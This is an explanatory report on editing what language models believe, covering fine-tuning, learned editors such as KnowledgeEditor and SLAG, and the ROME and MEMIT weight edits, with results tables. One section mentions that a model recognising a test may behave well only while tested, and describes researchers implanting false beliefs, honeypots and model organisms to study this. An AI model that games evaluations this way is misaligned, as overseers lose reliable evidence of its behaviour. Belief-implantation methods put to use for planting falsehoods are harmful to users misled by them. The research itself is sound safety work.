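# Controlling What Large Language Models Believe

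## What would it mean to control what a language model believes?

Belief editing means deliberately changing what a large language model treats as true. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and picks up many claims about the world along the way. Some of those claims are wrong, others go out of date, and a few are dangerous to share. Researchers mostly call the work of changing them "model editing" or "knowledge editing". Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, counted at least 17 papers on it in 2023. They also pointed out that it is a new case of belief revision, a problem philosophers have studied for decades without resolving.

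In the talk *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, Hase called a model controllable if people can specify certain outputs for certain inputs, and described fine-grained control as fixing individual errors as they turn up. This standard is modest, because a developer who corrects one claim normally also wants the model to reason from the correction, leave its other beliefs alone, and keep the correction over time.

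### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers set the weights in a first stage called pre-training. They run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Whatever the model has learned about snakes or basketball players exists only as a pattern in these weights, and nobody enters the facts directly.

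Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. The model computes new activations in each conversation, using the same weights.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of how the two combine when a model completes the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". The account relies on features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for some property.

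1. An attention head, a component that moves information between words, carries the "Michael" feature over to the position of "Jordan".
2. A second kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, multiplies the activations at that position by a matrix of weights. This matrix responds strongly when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and so produces a single "Michael Jordan" feature.
3. A filter suppresses weak, accidental responses.
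4. A second weight matrix turns the "Michael Jordan" feature into the features that training has tied to it, such as playing basketball and belonging to the Chicago Bulls.
5. Another attention head carries these to the last word, where the model predicts "basketball".

The fact is stored in the fourth step. If $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the matching row of the second matrix, the output is the sum $\sum_i x_i w_i$. When "Michael Jordan" is the strongly active feature, the sum is mostly its row, which contains what the model has stored about him. In the simplest case, a single weight could link him to basketball.

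Real models represent far more features than they have units, so each feature is spread over many units and the same weights help store many facts. Where facts are stored also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced facts mainly to early MLP layers in GPT-type models, but more to the attention components in the Qwen family.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. To correct a model that classes vipers as invertebrates, a developer can supply the statement "A viper is a vertebrate" with the answer "true". An optimiser then adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to raise $p_\theta(\text{true} \mid \text{“A viper is a vertebrate”})$, the probability that the model gives to that answer. A direct weight edit is meant to achieve the same result through a calculated change to a few weight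 matrices. In its plain form, neither procedure specifies what should happen to anything else the model has stored about snakes, such as whether they have brains or venom.

### "Belief" as a working term

In this report, a belief is a claim that a model treats as true across its answers, reasoning and actions. This definition does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) takes this use of "belief" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Writing about raccoons, Dennett argued that even if we call an animal's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure", we still use the logic of belief to predict its behaviour. The paper prefers "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional account, must be true and justified, which is hard to establish for a language model's assertions.

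Another talk, Hase's *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, shows with an example why the term "belief" is useful. When asked whether whales have belly buttons, a model answers yes, on the grounds that all mammals develop attached to an umbilical cord. It also answers yes for platypuses, which are mammals that lay eggs, and makes up a brief period of umbilical attachment after hatching. The general belief that mammals have belly buttons explains both the right answer and the wrong one. It also suggests where to intervene, since changing that belief ought to change the platypus answer.

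Researchers dispute whether the term "belief" fits language models. Hase and colleagues (2024) took seriously the possibility that a model has no single set of beliefs and instead simulates whichever speaker fits the context. If so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes.

### From a player's team to a law of physics

Edits differ greatly in how much else has to change with them. A small example comes from the data that Hase and colleagues used in 2021, which includes the question of which team the player Ali Kanaan plays for. The stored answer is Sporting Al Riyadi Beirut. If he moves, the model needs a new team name and little else. Most editing research deals with facts of this form, written as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. The edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

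A taxonomic edit, such as "a viper is a vertebrate", looks just as small, but it assigns a thing to a category, and membership in that category implies other properties. A model that moves vipers from the invertebrates to the vertebrates should also revise whatever it had inferred from the old classification.

One of those inherited properties is having a brain. "A viper has a brain" is therefore an entailed claim, meaning that its truth follows from the target claim, the statement the edit is meant to change. The developer normally doesn't train on the entailed claim, but uses it to test whether the model has drawn the inference unaided. The developer also tests neutral neighbours, such as "A viper is venomous", to check that the edit has left them unchanged. This statement concerns the same animal, but being a vertebrate does not determine whether a viper is venomous.

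Principles are at the far end. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull between them to a quarter under the real inverse square law, but to an eighth under the false one. That difference affects every orbit, and it isn't obvious what else should change. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the Earth's year would change length or some mechanism would preserve it. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds, and implanted all of it. A developer editing a fact about a basketball player knows in advance what a successful edit looks like, but for gravity somebody has to invent that first.

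### Five parts of control

The degree of control over a belief is how closely an edit's result matches what the developer intended. We can split this into five parts, each shown here with a test for the viper edit.

| Part | Test |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the model now answer that a viper is a vertebrate, however the user words the question? |
| Consequences | Does it also answer that a viper has a brain? |
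| Containment | Are its answers about venom, and about whether Chile is a country, the same as before? |
| Strength | Is it as confident as the developer intended, including when a user argues back? |
| Duration | Does the belief survive later edits and further training? |

This division of the evidence is this report's own, and no standard scheme in the field matches it exactly. The first three parts correspond fairly closely to measures that Hase and colleagues set out in 2021: how often the edited model gives the desired answer to the target claim and its paraphrases, how often it gets entailed claims right, and how often its other answers stay the same.

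The strength of a belief is harder to define. The 2021 paper counted a belief as updated when the model's output changed, and acknowledged that this ignores the model's underlying probabilities. On a true-or-false question, a shift from 45% to 55% in the probability of "true" changes the answer and counts as an update, but a much larger shift from 55% to 95% does not. A stronger belief is also not always better, since a developer may want a model to lean one way on a disputed claim but still revise its view when given good evidence.

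Duration matters because, as the 2021 paper observed, developers are likely to want many updates to the same model, possibly over a long time. A common test procedure changes one belief, takes the measurements and restores the original weights before changing the next, so it cannot show whether the first change still holds after the tenth.

A model can succeed on one part and fail on another. For example, it may pass the content test perfectly and still deny that vipers have brains. Results also vary between models, and most published tests use open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) that are smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026.

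### Why a prompt leaves the stored belief in place

The easiest way to get a model to state a new fact is to include the fact in its input. A user can write it in the prompt, or software can look up a document and add the text automatically, which is known as retrieval. This is common practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to external databases of recent facts, along with continual fine-tuning, as a way to keep large models current without repeating pre-training.

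But a prompt acts only on activations, leaving the weights and whatever they store unchanged. Beckmann tentatively maps this onto a distinction philosophers draw between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. Dispositional beliefs would correspond to associations in the weights, and occurrent beliefs to features in the activations. If that is right, a prompt can change only occurrent beliefs. In practice, a fact supplied in a prompt doesn't affect how the model handles other relevant inputs that lack it, as Hase and colleagues noted for retrieval.

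The old belief also remains detectable while the new fact is in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective. With this prompting, Llama 3.3 70B used the false claims in practical tasks and rough numerical estimates. The effect weakened considerably when the researchers told the model to scrutinise its beliefs and answer from first principles. The model also often abandoned the claims when a second model argued against them over four turns, and its internal representations of them remained distinguishable from those of genuine knowledge.

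Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found much the same in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They placed false facts in a tagged slot in the prompt. In one comparison of 80 facts, the unmodified model went along with the fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. They also used a tool that translates activations into vocabulary. As the model processed text asserting the fact, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than they did with no fact in the prompt. Word counts are only indirect evidence of belief, but these are consistent with the model's behaviour.

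To make prompts better at changing what a model believes, researchers first fine-tuned the model on documents about many different false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. The model then asserted new tagged facts as its own far more often. The effect was designed to depend on the tag, and without it the model believed the false facts no more than it had before fine-tuning.

A prompt is enough for many products. If a chatbot only has to name a player's current team, the developer can paste in the roster. Prompting falls short when the model has to rely on the new claim in situations nobody foresaw, or when the goal is to remove the old belief.

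### Why people want this control

The most ordinary reason to control what a model believes is to correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers don't want to start over to fix a single mistake, such as a misclassified snake. The same problem recurs as facts change after the training text ends. In both cases, the main worry is probably containment, which means correcting one fact without making the model wrong about others.

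Strength matters more when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. Hase writes that a developer might want a model to unlearn things such as personal details, copyrighted material, and information that would help with cyberattacks or the synthesis of biological weapons. One approach overwrites the true information with plausible falsehoods, which must persist even when users try hard to recover the original information.

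Safety researchers also have reasons to deliberately give models false beliefs. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so researchers would like to be able to convince it that it isn't being tested, as Sutradhar and Roger explain. Researchers also use implanted beliefs to set up honeypots, which are situations designed to draw out bad behaviour where they can observe it, and to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw for study. These uses all require the model to act on the implanted belief. If it repeats the planted claim but still acts on its old belief, researchers learn nothing about how it would behave if it were really convinced.

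Some of this work goes beyond facts about the world. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents about their own specification, the text that sets out how a model should behave. Two models given the same alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described.

The technique for changing a model's belief is the same whether the new belief is true or false, benign or harmful. In 2021, Hase and colleagues proposed judging editing methods only by how well they correct mistakes, but conceded that it was unclear whether anyone could separate the ability to correct mistakes from the ability to introduce them.

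## What did Hase et al. find in 2021?

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* tested three parts of control (content, consequences and containment) on two small language models. Hase and colleagues could nearly always change a model's answer to a true-or-false question, but making its other answers consistent with the change was much harder. After an edit, the model still got about a quarter of entailed claims wrong. On another dataset, its answers to more than half of the neutral neighbouring claims changed when they should have stayed the same. The published version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), has the same main results.

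Both models had a little over 100 million parameters, the numbers (mostly weights) that training adjusts. Most of the work the paper built on also used models with well under a billion parameters.

### Earlier tests of consistency

If a model believes something, rewording the question shouldn't change its answer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this with 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations. In one pair, the model had to complete "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with the name of a television network. BERT-large, the most consistent of their models, gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs, even though the researchers had restricted it to plausible answers, which makes agreement easier. It was more consistent on facts it seemed to know. When at least one wording produced the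 right answer, 65.2% of pairs matched, compared with 48.1% when none did.

In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) studied entailment by fine-tuning a model called RoBERTa-large to apply the rule that if A is a type of B, and B has some property, then A has it too. In a typical test, the model read that mammals have belly buttons and had to judge whether a whale has one. The prompt left out the fact that whales are mammals, so the model had to supply it from its weights. It got 88.8% of such questions right, compared with 65.2% when it was given only the claim to be judged.

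The researchers also asked the model separately about the categories that each inference relied on. When it got all of these right, it answered the main question correctly 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.0% when it got some wrong and to 13.0% when it got all wrong. This is encouraging for taxonomic edits because it suggests that a model can reason from whatever category it has stored. But the researchers had trained the model on this kind of inference, and they hadn't edited the categories. A model might reason less well from a category that an edit has changed.

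In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tried to make a question-answering model's answers consistent without changing its weights. Its answers broke more than a quarter of the applicable rules in a set about animals and plants, mainly because it accepted too many false statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

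BeliefBank stores the model's answers in an external memory, each with a confidence score. A program called a constraint solver then looks for the changes that reduce contradictions with the smallest total penalty, where overruling a confident answer carries a larger penalty than overruling a doubtful one. For example, the model answered that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver dropped "vertebrate". Consistency rose from about 72% to about 95%, and accuracy also improved. But the solver sometimes overruled correct answers, such as that a rat is not a cat, because rats and cats share several properties, such as having tails. Like a prompt, BeliefBank does not change the beliefs stored in the model's weights.

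### Learned editors

The obvious way to change the weights is to fine-tune the model on one corrected example. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) fine-tuned every layer of a question-answering model this way. The target answer changed every time, but only 67.6% of the model's other answers stayed the same.

Their alternative, KnowledgeEditor, is a second neural network that learns to edit the first. In one example, the model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. The edit works as follows.

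1. The editor reads the question, the current answer and the desired answer, "Windhoek".
2. An algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to make "Windhoek" more likely.
3. The editor rescales the gradient weight by weight, adds a correction of its own, and sets how much of the result to apply.
4. The result is added to the model's weights.

Hase et al. trained the editor to change the target answer while keeping the model's output probabilities on other questions close to the originals. The model kept about 98% of its other answers. When they instead limited how far the weights could move, it kept fewer than half, so even a small change to the weights can alter many of a model's beliefs.

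KnowledgeEditor did not work on larger models. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, and it succeeded at most 4% of the time. Their own editor, MEND, succeeded 81% to 89% of the time. The gradient for a single example is the product of two vectors, so for a $d \times d$ weight matrix, MEND can work with $2d$ numbers instead of $d^2$, which matters when $d$ is around 10,000.

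Mitchell and colleagues measured containment on randomly chosen questions, which were very unlikely to be related to the edit. Such a test can miss unwanted changes to related answers. In one of their own examples, they edited a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, and it then named him as vice president too, though its earlier answer about the vice president was also wrong. Later methods, such as the one in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), first identify the layers involved in recalling facts and then edit those.

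### Six measures and four datasets

Hase and colleagues used four measures from this earlier work and added one for entailed claims and another for neutral neighbours. The viper edit illustrates all six.

| Measure | Question after the edit |
|---|---|
| Success on the target claim | Does the model now accept "A viper is a vertebrate"? |
| Success on paraphrases | Does it give the same answer to "Vipers are vertebrates"? |
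| Success on entailed claims | Does it accept "A viper has a brain"? |
| Neutral neighbours retained | Is its answer to "A viper is venomous" the same as before? |
| Random answers retained | Are its answers to claims such as "Chile is a country" the same as before? |
| Change in accuracy | Does it get as many of those random claims right as before? |

The last two measures don't always change together. If a model replaces one wrong answer with another, it has failed to retain its original answer, but its accuracy hasn't changed.

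The data came from four sources:

- FEVER has 115,409 true-or-false claims, such as "Tardigrades are also known as space bears."
- LeapOfThought, adapted from Talmor and colleagues, has 14,939 pairs made up of a fact and a claim that the fact settles. The viper example is one of them. The claim can also be false: if an amaranth is a herb, it doesn't have a nose.
- zsRE has 151,631 questions that need a short written answer, such as which team Ali Kanaan plays for, along with paraphrases.
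- Wikidata5m is a database of more than 20 million facts. The researchers used it to build pairs of questions about the same person, for instance which award Mary Good received and where she studied.

The researchers could test entailed claims only with LeapOfThought and neutral neighbours only with Wikidata5m. The paper therefore has no edit for which we know both whether the right beliefs changed and whether similar ones stayed the same. The question about venom is only an illustration, because the researchers had no neutral neighbours for their taxonomic edits.

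Hase and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) for the true-or-false tasks and BART-base (139 million) for the written answers, training five copies for each dataset. They also made the editing task harder by mainly testing whether an edit could correct a mistake. Earlier researchers had mostly replaced a model's answer with another to which the model already gave a relatively high probability. On zsRE, Hase and colleagues' own editor succeeded 97.4% of the time with such alternatives and 94.5% with corrections.

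### The SLAG objective

SLAG, short for "Sequential, Local, and Generalizing", is a new way of training KnowledgeEditor. Its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{para}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{neutral}} + \lambda_5 L_{\text{random}}$$

Each $\lambda$ is a number that scales its term. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights before the edit and $\theta^*$ its weights after. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the possible answers to $x$.

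- $L_{\text{target}}$ is the cross-entropy between $f_{\theta^*}(x)$ and the desired answer $y^*$. For a true-or-false question, this is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the edited model gives to $y^*$. It is small when the edited model confidently accepts that a viper is a vertebrate.
- $L_{\text{para}}$ is the average cross-entropy for paraphrases of the target claim, with the same desired answer.
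- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average cross-entropy for entailed claims. Each of these has its own correct answer, such as "true" for "A viper has a brain."
- $L_{\text{neutral}}$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(f_{\theta^*}(x_N)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_N))$ over neutral neighbours $x_N$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. This term penalises the editor for changing the answer about venom.
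- $L_{\text{random}}$ is the same quantity for randomly chosen claims.

The editor needs the additional claims only during training. To make an edit, a user supplies just the target claim and the desired answer, and the edit is supposed to carry over correctly to everything else.

SLAG also splits each edit into several small steps, and it can train the editor on a series of edits. For $r$ edits in a row, the loss is

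$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sequential}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i^*, \theta_{t+i})$$

where $\theta_{t+i}$ stands for the weights after the first $i$ edits. Each edit starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, so the editor gets practice on models that it has already altered.

The researchers used only some of the full formula's terms in their main experiments, tuning the choice for each dataset. They kept only the target and random terms for three datasets and added the paraphrase term for Wikidata5m. The editors in these experiments were therefore not trained directly on entailed claims or neutral neighbours.

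### Consistency before editing

Before any edits, the zsRE model gave the same answer to 69.5% of paraphrase pairs, and the Wikidata5m model to only 25.8%. Consistency was low partly because the models answered only 21.0% and 10.2% of the questions correctly, respectively, and were often guessing rather than expressing a stable belief. When the zsRE model answered the original question correctly, its paraphrase consistency was 91.8%.

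Consistency under entailment looked better. When the LeapOfThought model correctly accepted a fact, it also got the entailed claim right 85.6% of the time, but it scored only 16.5% on a related test based on the contrapositive.

The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A". If being a vertebrate implies having a brain, then a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates. Hase et al. took the cases where the model got the implied claim wrong and checked whether it also rejected the fact that implies it. It usually didn't, which in this example would mean believing that vipers are vertebrates but don't have brains.

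The two scores differ so much because they are based on the same contradictions but use different totals. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, out of 1,000 pairs, the model accepts about 937 of the facts and gets the entailed claim wrong in about 135 of those cases. These contradictions are 14% of the accepted facts, which gives the high score. The model gets about 164 entailed claims wrong in total, and the contradictions make up 82% of them, which gives the low score.

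The contrapositive score is low largely because the model rarely rejects a fact. Every fact in LeapOfThought is true, and Hase and colleagues thought the model was too prone to answering "true", much like the model in BeliefBank. The high score of 85.6% probably reflects what the model had learned directly about brains and noses more than what it had inferred from categories. The researchers had fine-tuned it on claims of this kind, and it got 83.7% of them right overall, only about two points lower than in cases where it accepted the relevant fact.

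### One edit at a time

The table compares three ways of editing. The ordinary optimisers are AdamW for FEVER and SGD for the other datasets, both standard algorithms for fine-tuning. Each cell gives the percentage after one edit, then the percentage after ten edits in a row.

| Measure | Ordinary optimiser | KnowledgeEditor | SLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target claims, FEVER | 100 → 92.8 | 99.98 → 74.1 | 99.99 → 91.3 |
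| Target claims, LeapOfThought | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 96.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Entailed claims, LeapOfThought | 72.5 → 61.3 | 74.5 → 49.3 | 75.5 → 50.5 |
| Target claims, zsRE | 99.4 → 82.7 | 84.7 → 0.1 | 94.3 → 87.6 |
| Target claims, Wikidata5m | 98.1 → 56.8 | 74.6 → 0 | 87.6 → 58.3 |
| Neutral neighbours retained, Wikidata5m | 41.5 → 6.4 | 40.8 → 0 | 47.9 → 7.4 |
| Random answers retained, Wikidata5m | 58.6 → 26.4 | 53.6 → 0 | 63.5 → 27.8 |

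A single edit almost always changed the model's answer on the target claim in the true-or-false tasks, where the model only has to switch to the other answer. Edits also carried over well to new wordings. After SLAG edits, paraphrase consistency rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on the zsRE questions the model had got wrong, and from 24.7% to 84.6% on Wikidata5m.

Entailed claims are the more important test for taxonomic edits. The model got 58.3% of them right before an edit and 72% to 76% after, depending on the method. The SLAG edit added about 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, which means it removed fewer than half of the errors on entailed claims. The margin is wide partly because the model made few mistakes to correct, roughly 270 per copy judging by its accuracy.

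Training the editor on entailed claims didn't help. In a trial with one copy of the model, it changed success on those claims from 76.4% to 71.9%, which is within the margin of error. The data may explain this. When a fact in LeapOfThought is false, its claim could be either true or false, so the researchers could train on entailed claims only when an edit changed "false" to "true". Less than 10% of the training data qualified, so they had to repeat those examples.

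Containment was worse; on Wikidata5m, the models kept only 41% to 48% of their answers about neutral neighbours. With SLAG, they kept 47.9% of these and 63.5% of their answers to random questions. (The paper's text misprints the second figure as 61.5%.) The damage was therefore greater near the edit, where random questions are unlikely to reveal it.

The model had answered only about one question in ten correctly before the edits, so most of the answers that changed were probably wrong to begin with. These figures therefore don't mean that the edits erased half of what it knew about each person. Its overall accuracy fell by 2 or 3 percentage points, equivalent to between a sixth and a third of the answers it had got right.

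Training can improve containment, at least for the kinds of claims the editor is trained on. When the researchers added the neutral-neighbour term to the training objective for a Wikidata5m editor, the share of neighbours retained rose from 47.2% to 56.9%, while success on the target claim and its paraphrases hardly changed. On FEVER, removing the random term cut the share of random answers retained from 98.3% to 40.4%.

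The ordinary optimisers did surprisingly well, matching or beating both learned editors on target claims in every dataset and keeping 98.8% of random answers on FEVER. Fine-tuning had done poorly in De Cao and colleagues' experiments. Hase and colleagues tuned the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps separately for each dataset, so part of the learned editors' apparent advantage may have come from comparing them with poorly tuned fine-tuning. SLAG still did better on some measures, including retaining random answers on zsRE (80.5%, against 74.7% for SGD), but it needed a large training set and an editor with about three quarters as many parameters as the model it edited.

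### Ten edits in a row

The researchers also made ten edits in a row before measuring anything, which did far more damage. On Wikidata5m, the models kept only 6% to 7% of their answers about neutral neighbours with SGD or SLAG, and none with KnowledgeEditor. With the two learned editors, success on entailed claims fell to about 50%, the level expected from chance.

KnowledgeEditor, which was trained only on single edits, failed completely on the written-answer tasks. After ten edits, the zsRE model's accuracy fell by 21.0 percentage points, to zero. Training SLAG on ten edits in a row prevented this collapse, and SLAG slightly outperformed SGD on written answers. The ordinary optimisers remained clearly better on true-or-false questions. On FEVER, AdamW preserved 91.9% of random answers, compared with 70.3% for SLAG.

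Mitchell and colleagues had more success at applying many edits at once. MEND achieved 67% success with 125 simultaneous edits to BART-base, and accuracy on other questions fell by only about one percentage point. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Mitchell and colleagues used plausible alternatives as the new answers, which makes edits easier, and didn't test neutral neighbours.

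### Belief graphs

Hase and colleagues also mapped which beliefs in a model affect which others. For each claim in a test set, they used an ordinary optimiser to flip the model's answer and recorded every other answer that changed. In the resulting belief graph, each claim is a point, and an arrow from one claim to another means that editing the first changed the answer to the second.

The FEVER graph has 10,444 claims and 1.88 million arrows, and the researchers found no clear reason for most of the arrows they inspected. For example, editing the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is on the album *Nextlevelism* changed the model's answer about when the singer Bessie Smith died. Editing the date of Smith's death changed its answer about who wrote the film *Despicable Me 2*.

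Some claims were much more connected than others. In the LeapOfThought graph of 8,642 claims, editing any one of the most influential 5% changed more than 3,000 other answers. The researchers called claims like these "core" beliefs. But an edit that changes a third of a model's answers may simply be a clumsy edit, and in a talk about the paper Hase and colleagues described 5% of updates as "highly damaging". Since the only way to draw the graph is to edit the model, it reflects the side effects of the editing method as well as the organisation of the model's beliefs.

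The researchers summarised each graph with a measure called update-transitivity. Suppose that editing A changes B, and editing B changes C. Update-transitivity is how often editing A also changes C. It was 66.6% for FEVER and 24.4% for a sample of 4,000 LeapOfThought claims. Hase and colleagues would expect a logically consistent model to score 100%, though they note that another belief might affect the link between B and C.

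However, a high score wouldn't show that the connections make sense. Editing the claim about "Hot Right Now" did change the answer about *Despicable Me 2*, so this absurd chain counts as a success. Placing the same number of arrows at random would give only about 2% for FEVER and 13% for LeapOfThought, so the models scored well above chance. A likely explanation is that some answers are fragile and change after almost any edit. In the LeapOfThought graph, 5% of claims each changed when any one of more than 5,300 others was edited, well over half the dataset. If C is one of these claims, editing A will probably change it regardless of B.

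### What the results can support

The strongest conclusion is that a developer can't judge an edit by checking only the target claim and a few unrelated facts. Edits that looked nearly perfect on the target claim still left many entailed claims wrong, and they did more damage to neutral neighbours than to random claims. The exact percentages are less useful.

Both models were small, and the researchers had fine-tuned each copy for a single task. The models could answer a question in the expected format, but couldn't reason about it at length, discuss it or act on it. In 2023, Hase and colleagues called the problem "still clearly unsolved" and suggested that larger models might have more consistent beliefs.

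The data was also noisy. LeapOfThought includes statements such as "A sunlight is a good health," and it isn't obvious what a model should conclude from accepting one. Wikidata5m lists Mabel Suffield, the name of J. R. R. Tolkien's mother, as another name for Tolkien, so a model that correctly gives different answers for the two people counts as inconsistent. FEVER labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false, though that is a matter of opinion.

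Finally, the paper counts a belief as changed only when the answer flips. This rule can hide a large loss of confidence, and it can exaggerate damage when the model was already close to undecided. De Cao and colleagues found that with their best version of KnowledgeEditor, most unwanted changes affected answers the model had been unsure about. Some of the strange connections in the belief graphs may therefore come from tiny shifts in confidence, but the published figures don't show how many.

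## Why is a single fact easier to overwrite than to contain?

The editing methods of 2021 had to be trained before they could change a single fact. From 2022, a new group of methods skipped this step and calculated the change to the weights directly. Overwriting a fact is the easy part because one layer of the model only has to give a new output for one input, which is an equation with an exact solution. Containing the edit is harder because the layer also has to keep its old outputs for all other inputs, many of which resemble the edited one.

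### Keys and values

In the earlier "Michael Jordan plays" example, a weight matrix turned the "Michael Jordan" feature into the facts tied to it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats this matrix, $W$, as a memory. Its input is a vector $k$, the key, which encodes the subject. Its output $v = Wk$, the value, encodes what the model has stored about that subject.

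"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The procedure first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". A second run added random noise to the subject's name, after which the model usually no longer answered "Seattle". Further runs kept the noise but restored activations from the first run at one place at a time, to measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Recovery was among the strongest in the middle layers at the subject's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Restoring the MLP layers there had much more effect than restoring attention.

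Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, has three steps.

1. Find the key $k_*$. The researchers put short random texts in front of the subject's name, run the model on each, and average the inputs to $W$ at the subject's last token.
2. Find the value $v_*$. An optimiser searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. It also tries to keep the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" the same, so that the subject doesn't turn into something else. No weights change yet.
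3. Replace $W$ with a matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys the layer receives in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia. The edited matrix changes the outputs for those keys less than any other matrix that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, measured by total squared error.

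Multiplying the change by some other key $k'$ gives the fraction of the edit that reaches it:

$$\text{leak}(k') = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

This fraction is always 1 for the edited key, so the overwrite succeeds. It is zero for another key only if the two keys are perpendicular after $C^{-1}$ has reduced the weight of directions that many subjects share.

A single edit with ROME works well across different subjects. Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that includes prompts about similar subjects. If an edit changes which country the model places Paris in, the model should still place Marseille in France. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on nearly every original prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true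 answer remained more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed every target answer, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

### The leak in two dimensions

Suppose that keys have only two dimensions and that $C$ is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The subject we want to edit has the key $k = (1, 0)$, and a similar subject has the key $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1.

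Let $r = v_* - Wk$ be the change we want in the edited subject's value. ROME adds $r\,(1, 0)$ to the matrix. The edited subject's value then moves by $r \times (1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0) = r$, as intended. Its neighbour's value moves by $r \times (1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8) = 0.6\,r$, so 60% of the edit leaks to the neighbour.

This doesn't necessarily change the neighbour's answer. If the model gave a high probability to Marseille being in France, 60% of a push toward another country may not be enough to change the answer. But a second edit with a similar key would push it again.

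### From one fact to thousands

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* extended this approach to many facts at once, in a method called MEMIT. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of $R$ be the desired changes in their values. MEMIT changes the matrix by

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is again a summary of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how heavily old facts count against new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error over old and new facts together. With $C_0$ as the identity matrix, MEMIT's formula would move our edited subject by only 50% and its neighbour by 30%. It reduces the leak by also weakening the edit.

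MEMIT partly makes up for this by spreading each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and recalculating the remaining change at each layer. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, it answered 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

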